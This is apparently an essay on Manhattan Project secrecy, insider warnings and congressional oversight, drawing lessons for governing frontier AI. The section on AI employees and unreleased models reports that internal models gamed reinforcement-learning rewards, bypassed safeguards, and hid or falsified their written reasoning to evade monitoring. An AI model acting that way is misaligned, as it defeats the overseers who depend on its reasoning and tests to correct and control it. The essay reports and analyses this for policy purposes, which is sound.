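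In February 1940 Szilard threatened to publish a paper on his graphite reactor. He sent it to a journal, asked the editor to hold it, and had Einstein tell Sachs that it would appear unless someone stopped it. This led to another meeting in April. In June Briggs dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Fermi and Szilard, because neither was a citizen and Congress might investigate if the project failed. According to Szilard, work on uranium then made no progress for another six months.

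### One pound of uranium

The British government received a much more specific warning. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. Joliot and others had imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium, but in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated the critical size, above which the material explodes, at "about one pound". Such a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city.

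They also explained that a factory could separate uranium-235 by existing methods, and that a mechanism would bring together two pieces that were each too small to explode. They warned that fallout would kill civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. But they knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale, so they argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Since separation would take months at best, they urged the government to start at once.

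The memorandum also suggested that officials look for German purchases of uranium, find out the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the chemist whose separation method Germany would probably use, and train squads to measure radiation. Frisch and Peierls identified the weak point in their argument, which was that the critical size rested on unconfirmed theory. They asked the government to at least separate a small amount of uranium, which would settle the matter.

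Frisch and Peierls's department head, Marcus Oliphant, sent their memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked Thomson to set up a group to investigate. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) reports that officials barred the two men from this group because they were refugees, though Thomson arranged for them to advise it. The group's final report, in the summer of 1941, strongly influenced the American programme.

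The estimate that made the case so persuasive was about a hundred times too low. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. The project would have looked far harder with the right figure, as Frisch and Peierls conceded it would if their estimate proved too low. But other scientists could check the estimate, and the bomb did turn out to be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Britain was also more receptive than the United States because it was already at war and Thomson had been worried about uranium since 1939.

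### Two warnings that failed

By 1945 the government knew far more than any single scientist, and the warnings were about its plans. On 11 June a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, addressed a report to the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They said it might then use the bomb on Japan if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

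Franck and colleagues feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons, a concern that Bohr had already taken to Roosevelt and Churchill. They argued that even if control was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because rivals would be more reluctant to enter the race without knowing that it worked. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

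Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee's scientific panel (Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) disagreed with it. In Compton's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, the panel wrote that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Army censors later inked out parts of the Franck report.

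Szilard had also tried to reach Truman that spring through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. In July Szilard wrote a petition. The first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard softened it to win more support. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, was signed by Szilard and 69 colleagues. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities.

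Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. At Oak Ridge, one of the project's other sites, the military stopped people signing because the wording implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves sent it to Stimson's office only in August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

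Groves had meanwhile looked for grounds to punish Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to find out whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British (the letter is reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Two undated lists in the Army's files sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project, which suggests that officials used the lists to retaliate.

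The petition almost certainly came too late. The Army had issued the order to use the bomb on 25 July, and the chemist Lilli Hornig, who worked at Los Alamos, thought the military had decided well before that. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan rejected. The terms were less detailed than Szilard wanted, but Truman could have argued that he had largely met the petition's condition. The Franck Report had a better chance, because it reached Washington eight weeks before Hiroshima and the president's advisers considered its main proposal. They rejected the proposal because they disagreed with the report about how to end the war and prevent the next one, and faster delivery would not have changed that.

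### What made a warning work

The warnings that led governments to act made a specific claim, came through someone the recipient trusted and asked for something the recipient could grant. Szilard's first letter to Joliot did none of these. The Einstein letter had a famous signature, a carrier with access to the president and a modest request, but it described the weapon only vaguely, and it led to a committee and $6,000. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum gave a number and a mechanism and proposed a first experiment. Oliphant vouched for Frisch and Peierls, and their memorandum started a national programme.

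The Franck Report also had all three, but it failed. Its proposal was specific, Franck was a Nobel laureate, and the government could have arranged a demonstration. But Frisch and Peierls wanted a government at war to build a powerful weapon, while Franck and his colleagues wanted one to hold back a weapon it had nearly finished. A warning seems to need stronger support when acting on it means giving something up. Half a dozen cases are too few to prove this, especially since the war made everyone more willing to build weapons, but the possibility matters for AI, where acting on many warnings would require companies to slow down.

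### AI employees and unreleased models

The AI warning that attracted the most attention in late 2026 reached officials through the press. On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

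The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, including by bypassing safeguards. Second, developers monitor models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before acting, but the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning. Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

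An Anthropic spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). Neither company said it would stop releasing frontier models.

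Some legislators took the report seriously. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Both are Democrats, and neither had the support of a majority. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, said that labs with unsafe models would have to shut down, but he dismissed the fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*.

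Compared with the nuclear warnings, the Axios report was strong on mechanism, but it contained no test result that an official could check and no request that the sources agreed on. Because the sources were anonymous, nobody could call them to testify. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, carried the names of 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of regulating the pace of AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and an open letter cannot include confidential evidence.

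### Legal channels

An employee with confidential evidence needs someone to report it to and protection for reporting it. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that staff at frontier companies should be able to report risks to public safety or national security to appropriate government offices without fear of retaliation. Existing and proposed laws only partly provide for this.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report dangers. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly,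 a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The main gap in these provisions is that they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model, may not be covered.

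The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, protecting contractors as well as employees who report to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. They could report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law. Anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

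In the European Union, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU's general whistleblower directive would start protecting people who report breaches of the Act. That protection doesn't cover people who report a danger that breaches no rule, and European employment law probably offers little help to someone working in San Francisco.

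### Mistaken insiders and misplaced trust

Insiders who warn of a danger are often wrong, which is one objection to encouraging such reports, but experts who dismiss a danger make mistakes too. Szilard's 1934 mechanism did not work, and in 1939 he and Fermi believed that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction until the physicist George Placzek showed them their error. AI employees may likewise mistake a badly designed test for a dangerous model, or describe a dispute about strategy as a safety problem. However, Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all considered a bomb remote or impractical six years before Hiroshima, so a government that waits for insiders to agree may wait too long.

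Insiders can also tell the wrong people. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls at Los Alamos, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. The Axios sources did nothing comparable and revealed no method, but they told every rival company that much stronger models already exist. That information was useful to rivals if Wiener was right about how much it helps an imitator to know that something has been done.

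A protected channel to a named office partly addresses both objections. Unlike newspaper readers, officials can question the employee, ask the company for its test results and have specialists repeat the tests. They can also keep the details confidential. Employees who trust the office have less reason to go to a journalist, and going to one without trying the office first is harder to justify.

The office must have the skill to judge the warnings it receives, however, and a state attorney general's staff are mainly lawyers. It must also be independent of the people the warning concerns. Szilard's petition went through the proper channel, but that meant going through Groves, who opposed it and disliked Szilard. Even an independent office may ignore a report. SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger internally, but it does not require the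 attorney general to reply to reports.

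## What happens when knowledge is split into compartments?

The Army stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium-235, because it would have revealed to workers there what they were making. Most of them did not know, because Groves had restricted each worker's knowledge to a small part of the project. Such compartments limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but they can also keep workers ignorant of a danger in their own plant and legislators ignorant of what they are paying for.

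### Groves's rule

Before the Army took over American uranium research, the civilian agencies running it already kept research groups apart. The Army extended the practice to almost everything, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Its regulations limited both the kind and the amount of information a person could have to what the job required. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Officials split up the plant blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one set, and had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers split their raw material orders among several firms. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant heard a plausible but false account of what it produced. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself,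 according to Wellerstein's *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013).

Very few people had access across compartments. Groves did, as did the Top Policy Group above him, whose members Atomic Archive lists as Stimson, Vice President Henry Wallace, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Rank alone did not give anyone access, and Groves wrote that the policy covered "everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress".

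Groves believed that compartments also made people work better, by making them "stick to their knitting". Many scientists disagreed. The prominent physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had uranium-235 for bombs eighteen months earlier, but that nobody had put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment".

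Nobody can test Szilard's figure, and Szilard had fought Groves for years. Franck is a more persuasive witness because he accepted part of the Army's case. In September 1945 he said that the officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be", but that the policy came at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

### Los Alamos as a partial exception

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had looser internal rules. Oppenheimer, its director, argued that the scientists had to be able to talk freely to one another, and in return he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Under the rules he had settled by June 1943, anyone whose work would benefit from a document could read it. Nobody regulated conversation, though his staff urged people to think before they spoke.

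The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that the speakers discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also thought such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. The two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

Groves had accepted a similar risk when he chose Oppenheimer, who had donated to Communist-supported causes and had Communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer regardless of what their files contained, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Groves's priority was to finish the bomb quickly, and he relaxed his own rules when they got in the way.

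Groves relaxed the rules much less between sites. Los Alamos scientists could not discuss production schedules, or engineering details at Oak Ridge or the Chicago laboratory, although they needed this information for their work. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only information that would help both. The agreement named the people who could take part and ruled out several subjects, including weapons and the reactors that would make plutonium. To discuss the most sensitive permitted matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict.

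### What Oak Ridge did not know

The physicist Richard Feynman described the best-known case of harm from compartments years later in *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge was starting to produce small amounts of uranium-235, and its staff kept getting the purity measurements wrong despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and look. The Army objected because it wanted to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

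At the plant he saw men wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked, "Won't it explode?"

The Army had considered the danger but misjudged it. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at causing fission, which physicists at Los Alamos considered elementary. Feynman recalled that in water, less than a tenth of the amount needed for a bomb, perhaps only a hundredth, could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

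Oppenheimer had one group calculate how much material could safely come together in solution, and another group do the same for dry powder. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to present the results and found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium in one room without considering the boxes on the other side of the wall.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's engineers the safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman thought nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. He told the colonel, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. The main remedies were simple ones, such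 as adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* places Feynman's visit at the Y-12 plant in 1944. He said the plant would have blown up if nobody had dealt with the problem. The accident he explained would have irradiated people rather than destroyed the site, and he was a practised storyteller describing his own success. Still, his account makes the cause of the danger clear enough. The engineers could not ask about slow neutrons because they did not know they were missing anything, and the officers who controlled the information did not understand it well enough to see who needed it.

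Feynman's other example is about speed. The Army had assigned young soldiers with engineering ability to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of the work. The soldiers began working at night and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. The group also had a new supervisor and had learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose cannot account for the whole ninefold increase in speed. Still, the result is evidence against Groves's belief that people worked best when they knew only their own task.

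### How Congress paid for the bomb

Congress paid for the project through ordinary War Department budget lines. The money came from Corps of Engineers funds and an account called "Expediting Production", as Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained to Stimson in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). When the department needed more, officials told a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session that a secret project required it. The members therefore knew that the project existed and was expensive, but not what it was for.

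Senator Harry Truman nearly found out about the atomic bomb project in 1943. His Senate committee investigated waste and corruption in defence spending, and in June it began asking about land the government was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the plutonium works at Hanford. (According to the Nuclear Museum, the inquiry began instead with unexplained millions going into "Expediting Production".) Groves wanted no publicity and had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone.

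Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June. In an unofficial copy of the transcript, posted on a blog as *Truman* (2005), Stimson calls the plant part of "a very important secret development" and himself one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. He understated the number, since the Top Policy Group alone had five members, but Truman could not have known that. Truman told Stimson he didn't need to hear any more. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he dropped the matter on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project. Truman did not learn what the project was until he became president.

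The committee's interest later returned despite the agreement. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state, and the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn. Patterson also recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department had refused.

By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than its hidden accounts could supply. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and decided that a few members of Congress now had a need to know. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

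On 18 February Stimson, Bush and Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and the estimated total. Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee.

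These seven learned far more than the House subcommittee had, including what the weapon could do and how the Army might use it. In exchange, the House leaders promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. The senators promised to help, stay silent and prevent public discussion. There is no record of any of the seven asking for a further report or an independent check of the costs, and their main task became keeping their colleagues from asking questions.

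### Engel and the tour of Oak Ridge

Engel, the representative who threatened to attack the budget, sat on the Appropriations Committee. He had heard rumours of waste and would not take his leaders' word. Patterson had once talked him out of visiting the project. On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves went to see him in the office of his colleague John Taber. By then the project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents.

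Patterson told the congressmen that he did not know what the project was for, but that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it and some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. He also scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out how the department spent public money and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

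Taber and another member proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and suggested that congressional leaders choose a few discreet members to visit the main sites. The department had only days to decide, because the House was about to debate the project's funding. Stimson and Taber persuaded Engel to drop his objections on the floor by promising him a visit to some of the project's installations.

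In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, spent two days at Oak Ridge. Groves and the district engineer guided them, and the members came back convinced the government had spent the money well. The senators' tour took place only after the war.

Engel got more information from the War Department than Truman had, because he was willing to hold up its funding. But he and his colleagues saw only what Groves chose to show them. They had no expert of their own to question him, and he was not always reliable. He misled Congress about the effects of radiation, at first out of ignorance and later on purpose, according to Kaplan's *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (2023).

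### Which secrets held

The Manhattan Project kept most of Congress ignorant of the bomb until Hiroshima. It also kept the subject mostly out of the press, with the help of voluntary censorship and some luck. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Groves had hesitated to make the request, fearing it might do more harm than good. His staff and the Army's censors watched about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

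Some information got out anyway. According to FAS, Protestant ministers in the South preached in 1943 about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article about a "forbidden city" at Los Alamos. It named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, estimated the town's population, described how mechanics passed unfinished work from one to another, and reported rumours of huge explosions. Groves stopped any follow-up and considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Wellerstein calls the article the worst of the wartime press leaks, because a spy who read it would have known where to look. The Axis powers seem to have done little about it, if they noticed.

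Soviet espionage was much more successful. Security officers found Soviet informants at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, and had them dismissed. According to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), an internal history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. That was wrong, because the most damaging spies were at Los Alamos, and the project's investigators did not learn of them until after the war.

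Fuchs, who had come with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data on the implosion of the plutonium bomb. The Department of Energy points out that the two did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could use Hall's material to check what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist, passed on rough sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges that produced the implosion.

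Oppenheimer's open discussions may have contributed to these losses. Greenglass, as a technician, was excluded from the colloquium, and he had less to give than the two physicists. But Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have given him some of the project's most valuable secrets. Compartments limit how much each insider learns, but they offer little protection against a disloyal expert at the centre of the work.

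Secrecy about the atomic bomb worked best against people who had no access and were willing to stop asking. Truman and the congressional leaders accepted an official's word that silence would help win the war, but Soviet intelligence recruited people who already worked on the project.

### Special access programmes and the eight leaders

Historians have traced much of modern American secrecy to the Manhattan Project. Garry Wills argues that its secret work and funding became a model for later governments, though Aftergood (2010), in *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy*, finds his thesis not always clear or consistent. The project's closest modern equivalent is the special access programme, which restricts access more tightly than its level of classification would normally require.

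US law now requires the executive branch to tell Congress about such programmes, which Congress once depended on a president's goodwill to hear about. Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code applies to Defense Department programmes, and section 3093 of title 50 applies to covert action, meaning operations intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role.

| Activity | Who in Congress must hear of it | When |
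|---|---|---|
| Special access programme | Armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | At least 30 days before it starts, then in annual reports |
| "Waived" special access programme | Chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | In place of the details in the usual reports |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees of both houses | Normally before it starts |
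| Covert action in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight leaders: the heads of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | Normally before it starts |

The secretary of defense can waive normal reporting on a programme, case by case, if including the information would harm national security. A president who limits notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders must give reasons in writing. The other members of the intelligence committees must be told that the restricted notice exists and receive a general description of it. After 180 days the president must either give them full access or explain again why access remains limited. Secretary of War Henry Stimson faced no such deadline for informing Congress about the Manhattan Project in 1944. The House appropriations subcommittee heard about the project only in general terms,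 and most other members of Congress learned nothing official about it.

Critics often complain that the eight leaders can do little with what they hear. In practice they usually attend briefings without staff and are not allowed to discuss the matter with colleagues. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney after a restricted briefing on NSA surveillance. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or counsel to consult he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. The law also requires the president to notify the leaders but not to get their consent. A leader who objects can protest in private, but cutting off funding requires the votes of colleagues who do not know what they would be voting on.

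Defenders of restricted notice answer that a president who had to tell whole committees might delay telling anyone, and that some operations would put lives at risk if they leaked. This is a good reason to keep the group small, but a weaker one for excluding all staff. Suppose 200 officials already know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the rate assumed in the earlier examples. Letting each of the eight leaders bring two cleared advisers would raise the chance of a leak from 87% to 89%. If only ten officials knew, the same sixteen advisers would raise it from 10% to 23%, so the objection is stronger when very few people know about an operation.

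### Fewer leaks, more uncorrected errors

The same arithmetic shows that compartments reduce the harm from leaks but also make mistakes harder to catch. Imagine that 100 people share a secret whose full exposure would do 100 units of harm, and that each has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a year. If everyone knows everything, the chance of a leak is 63% and the expected harm is 63 units. If they work in ten groups of ten, each knowing a different tenth of the secret, the chance of a leak is the same, but the expected harm falls to about 10 units. The number of pairs of people who can compare notes also falls, from 4,950 to 450, which removes about nine in ten of the opportunities for one person to catch another's mistake.

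Real secrets rarely divide evenly. A group that holds the most valuable part can do most of the damage alone, as Fuchs did. The losses from keeping people apart are also uneven. Most pairs of people have nothing useful to tell each other, but a single missed conversation between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge could have killed people.

The value of a compartment therefore depends on what it contains. Keeping the bomb's design from the engineers at Oak Ridge hardly hindered them, because they could separate uranium without it. But the Army also withheld information they needed about how uranium behaves in water. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it limits knowledge of an unreleased model to a small team. It can keep the training method within that team, but engineers elsewhere who give the model access to their systems need to know whether it has tried to get around its safeguards.

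Somebody also has to notice when a compartment conceals a danger, and the people inside it often cannot. Compton's remedy, proposed in December 1942, was to increase the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization". Segrè briefly did this job at Oak Ridge, but only because the plant's measurements were wrong and he refused to accept the Army's first answer. To find such dangers reliably, an organisation has to give a few technically competent people access across its compartments and make it their job to look. Congress has the same need when it oversees secret programmes, and a congressional leader who is not allowed to bring an adviser cannot meet it.

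## What should an incoming leader be told, and when?

Harry Truman, vice president since January, became president on 12 April 1945 without knowing that the Manhattan Project existed, although as a senator he had agreed not to investigate one of its plants. According to Cirincione, in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?*, Truman later told his daughter that he saw Roosevelt only once or twice in those months and that Roosevelt never spoke to him confidentially about the war. Groves noted that Edward Stettinius learned the general situation soon after becoming secretary of state in December 1944, so Stettinius probably knew about the bomb before Truman did.

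### Thirteen days

After Truman's first cabinet meeting on 12 April, Stimson stayed behind and told him about a project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power. The next day James Byrnes told him "with great solemnity" that it could destroy the whole world, according to a book extract posted online as *day 34 book excerpt american arsenal* (2015). In this account, neither man told Truman when the weapon would be ready or what the Army planned to do with it.

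Eleven days later Truman still had no details. On 24 April Stimson asked him for a talk "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter" that affected foreign relations. Stimson explained in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945) that he had not pressed for a meeting earlier because of the pressure Truman was under. According to TIME's *Crossing the Moral Threshold*, Stimson and Groves were also in no particular hurry because they knew the important choices had already been made.

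Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April. Groves came in by a back door to avoid reporters, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005). They brought a 23-page memorandum by Groves and a three-page one by Stimson, and the meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson replied that they could not put it more concisely. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it difficult to imagine anyone absorbing so much new information in that time. Stimson's diary, quoted by Slavin in *When the president said yes to the bomb*, records Truman saying that he now understood perfectly why Stimson had refused to tell him before.

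### The two papers

Groves described how the project worked and what it would deliver. Stimson wrote a paper on what the bomb might do to international politics, which he later published almost in full in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947).

| Subject | Groves's memorandum | Stimson's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT | One bomb could destroy a whole city |
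| Readiness | First uranium bomb about 1 August, plutonium bombs every ten days from late August if work went well | Within four months |
| Use | Against Japan, by a specially trained air group | No plan given |
| Target cities and expected deaths | Not given | Not given |
| Other countries | No German or Japanese bomb in this war; Russian spying | Smaller nations or even groups might one day build a bomb in secret |
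| Cost | Nearly $1.5 billion by the end of March | Not given |
| After the war | Keep the American lead, work with Britain, secure uranium | No existing system of control would be adequate; inspection would have to go further than ever before |

Groves spent much of his paper on isotopes, factories and ore, which a president had little need to understand. Some of what Truman did need was hard to find. For example, the Quebec Agreement barred the United States from using the bomb against another country without British consent, but Groves put this in the tenth of sixteen sections. Bostrom would call this an information-burying hazard.

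Stimson's paper was much easier to take in. When he published it in 1947, he cut a reference to Russia as the one nation that could probably start production within a few years. He said the omission did not affect his argument, but American policy on sharing the bomb concerned Russia more than any other country.

The only step both papers proposed to Truman was a committee to prepare policy. Neither called for a decision on whether to use the bomb. Truman approved the committee when Stimson returned a week later, and it became the Interim Committee, with Byrnes as the president's representative. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant with houses around it.

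### What Truman understood about the targets

Wellerstein argues that Truman hardly made a decision to use the bomb, because the project was running without him and he was content to leave it to the people in charge. He did intervene over Kyoto, backing Stimson's wish to spare the former capital, which the planners had ranked as their best target.

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Stimson again gave Truman his reasons for sparing Kyoto. According to his diary, he argued that destroying the city might make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with Russia after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. The next day Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to make "soldiers and sailors" the target "and not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". The Army's order of the same day listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki, and did not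 mention sparing civilians.

Wellerstein thinks Truman believed what he wrote. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein's view is that Stimson had exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, so Truman thought he had chosen a military installation over a city. Stimson's notes never record him telling the president that civilians would die, and a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, as Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* points out.

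Truman may not have expected a second bomb so soon either. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram saying that the first bomb of the "tested type", the plutonium bomb, would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. The Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because he could not face killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

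Historians disagreed about Truman's role long before Wellerstein's book came out in December 2025. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin thought Truman made "a real decision" between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein found that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert Norris found that he decided only "not to override previous plans". Truman wrote in his memoirs, in a passage included in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, that the final decision of where and when to use the bomb was his. The National Security Archive (2017) concludes that he claimed more responsibility than the record supports, though it credits him with a part in sparing Kyoto.

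Sources disagree about whether Truman approved the bombing order of 25 July 1945. The Department of Energy writes that he did, as does an introduction to the text at *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945). Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it. Stimson and Marshall approved it, and they would not necessarily have thought Truman wanted or needed to see it.

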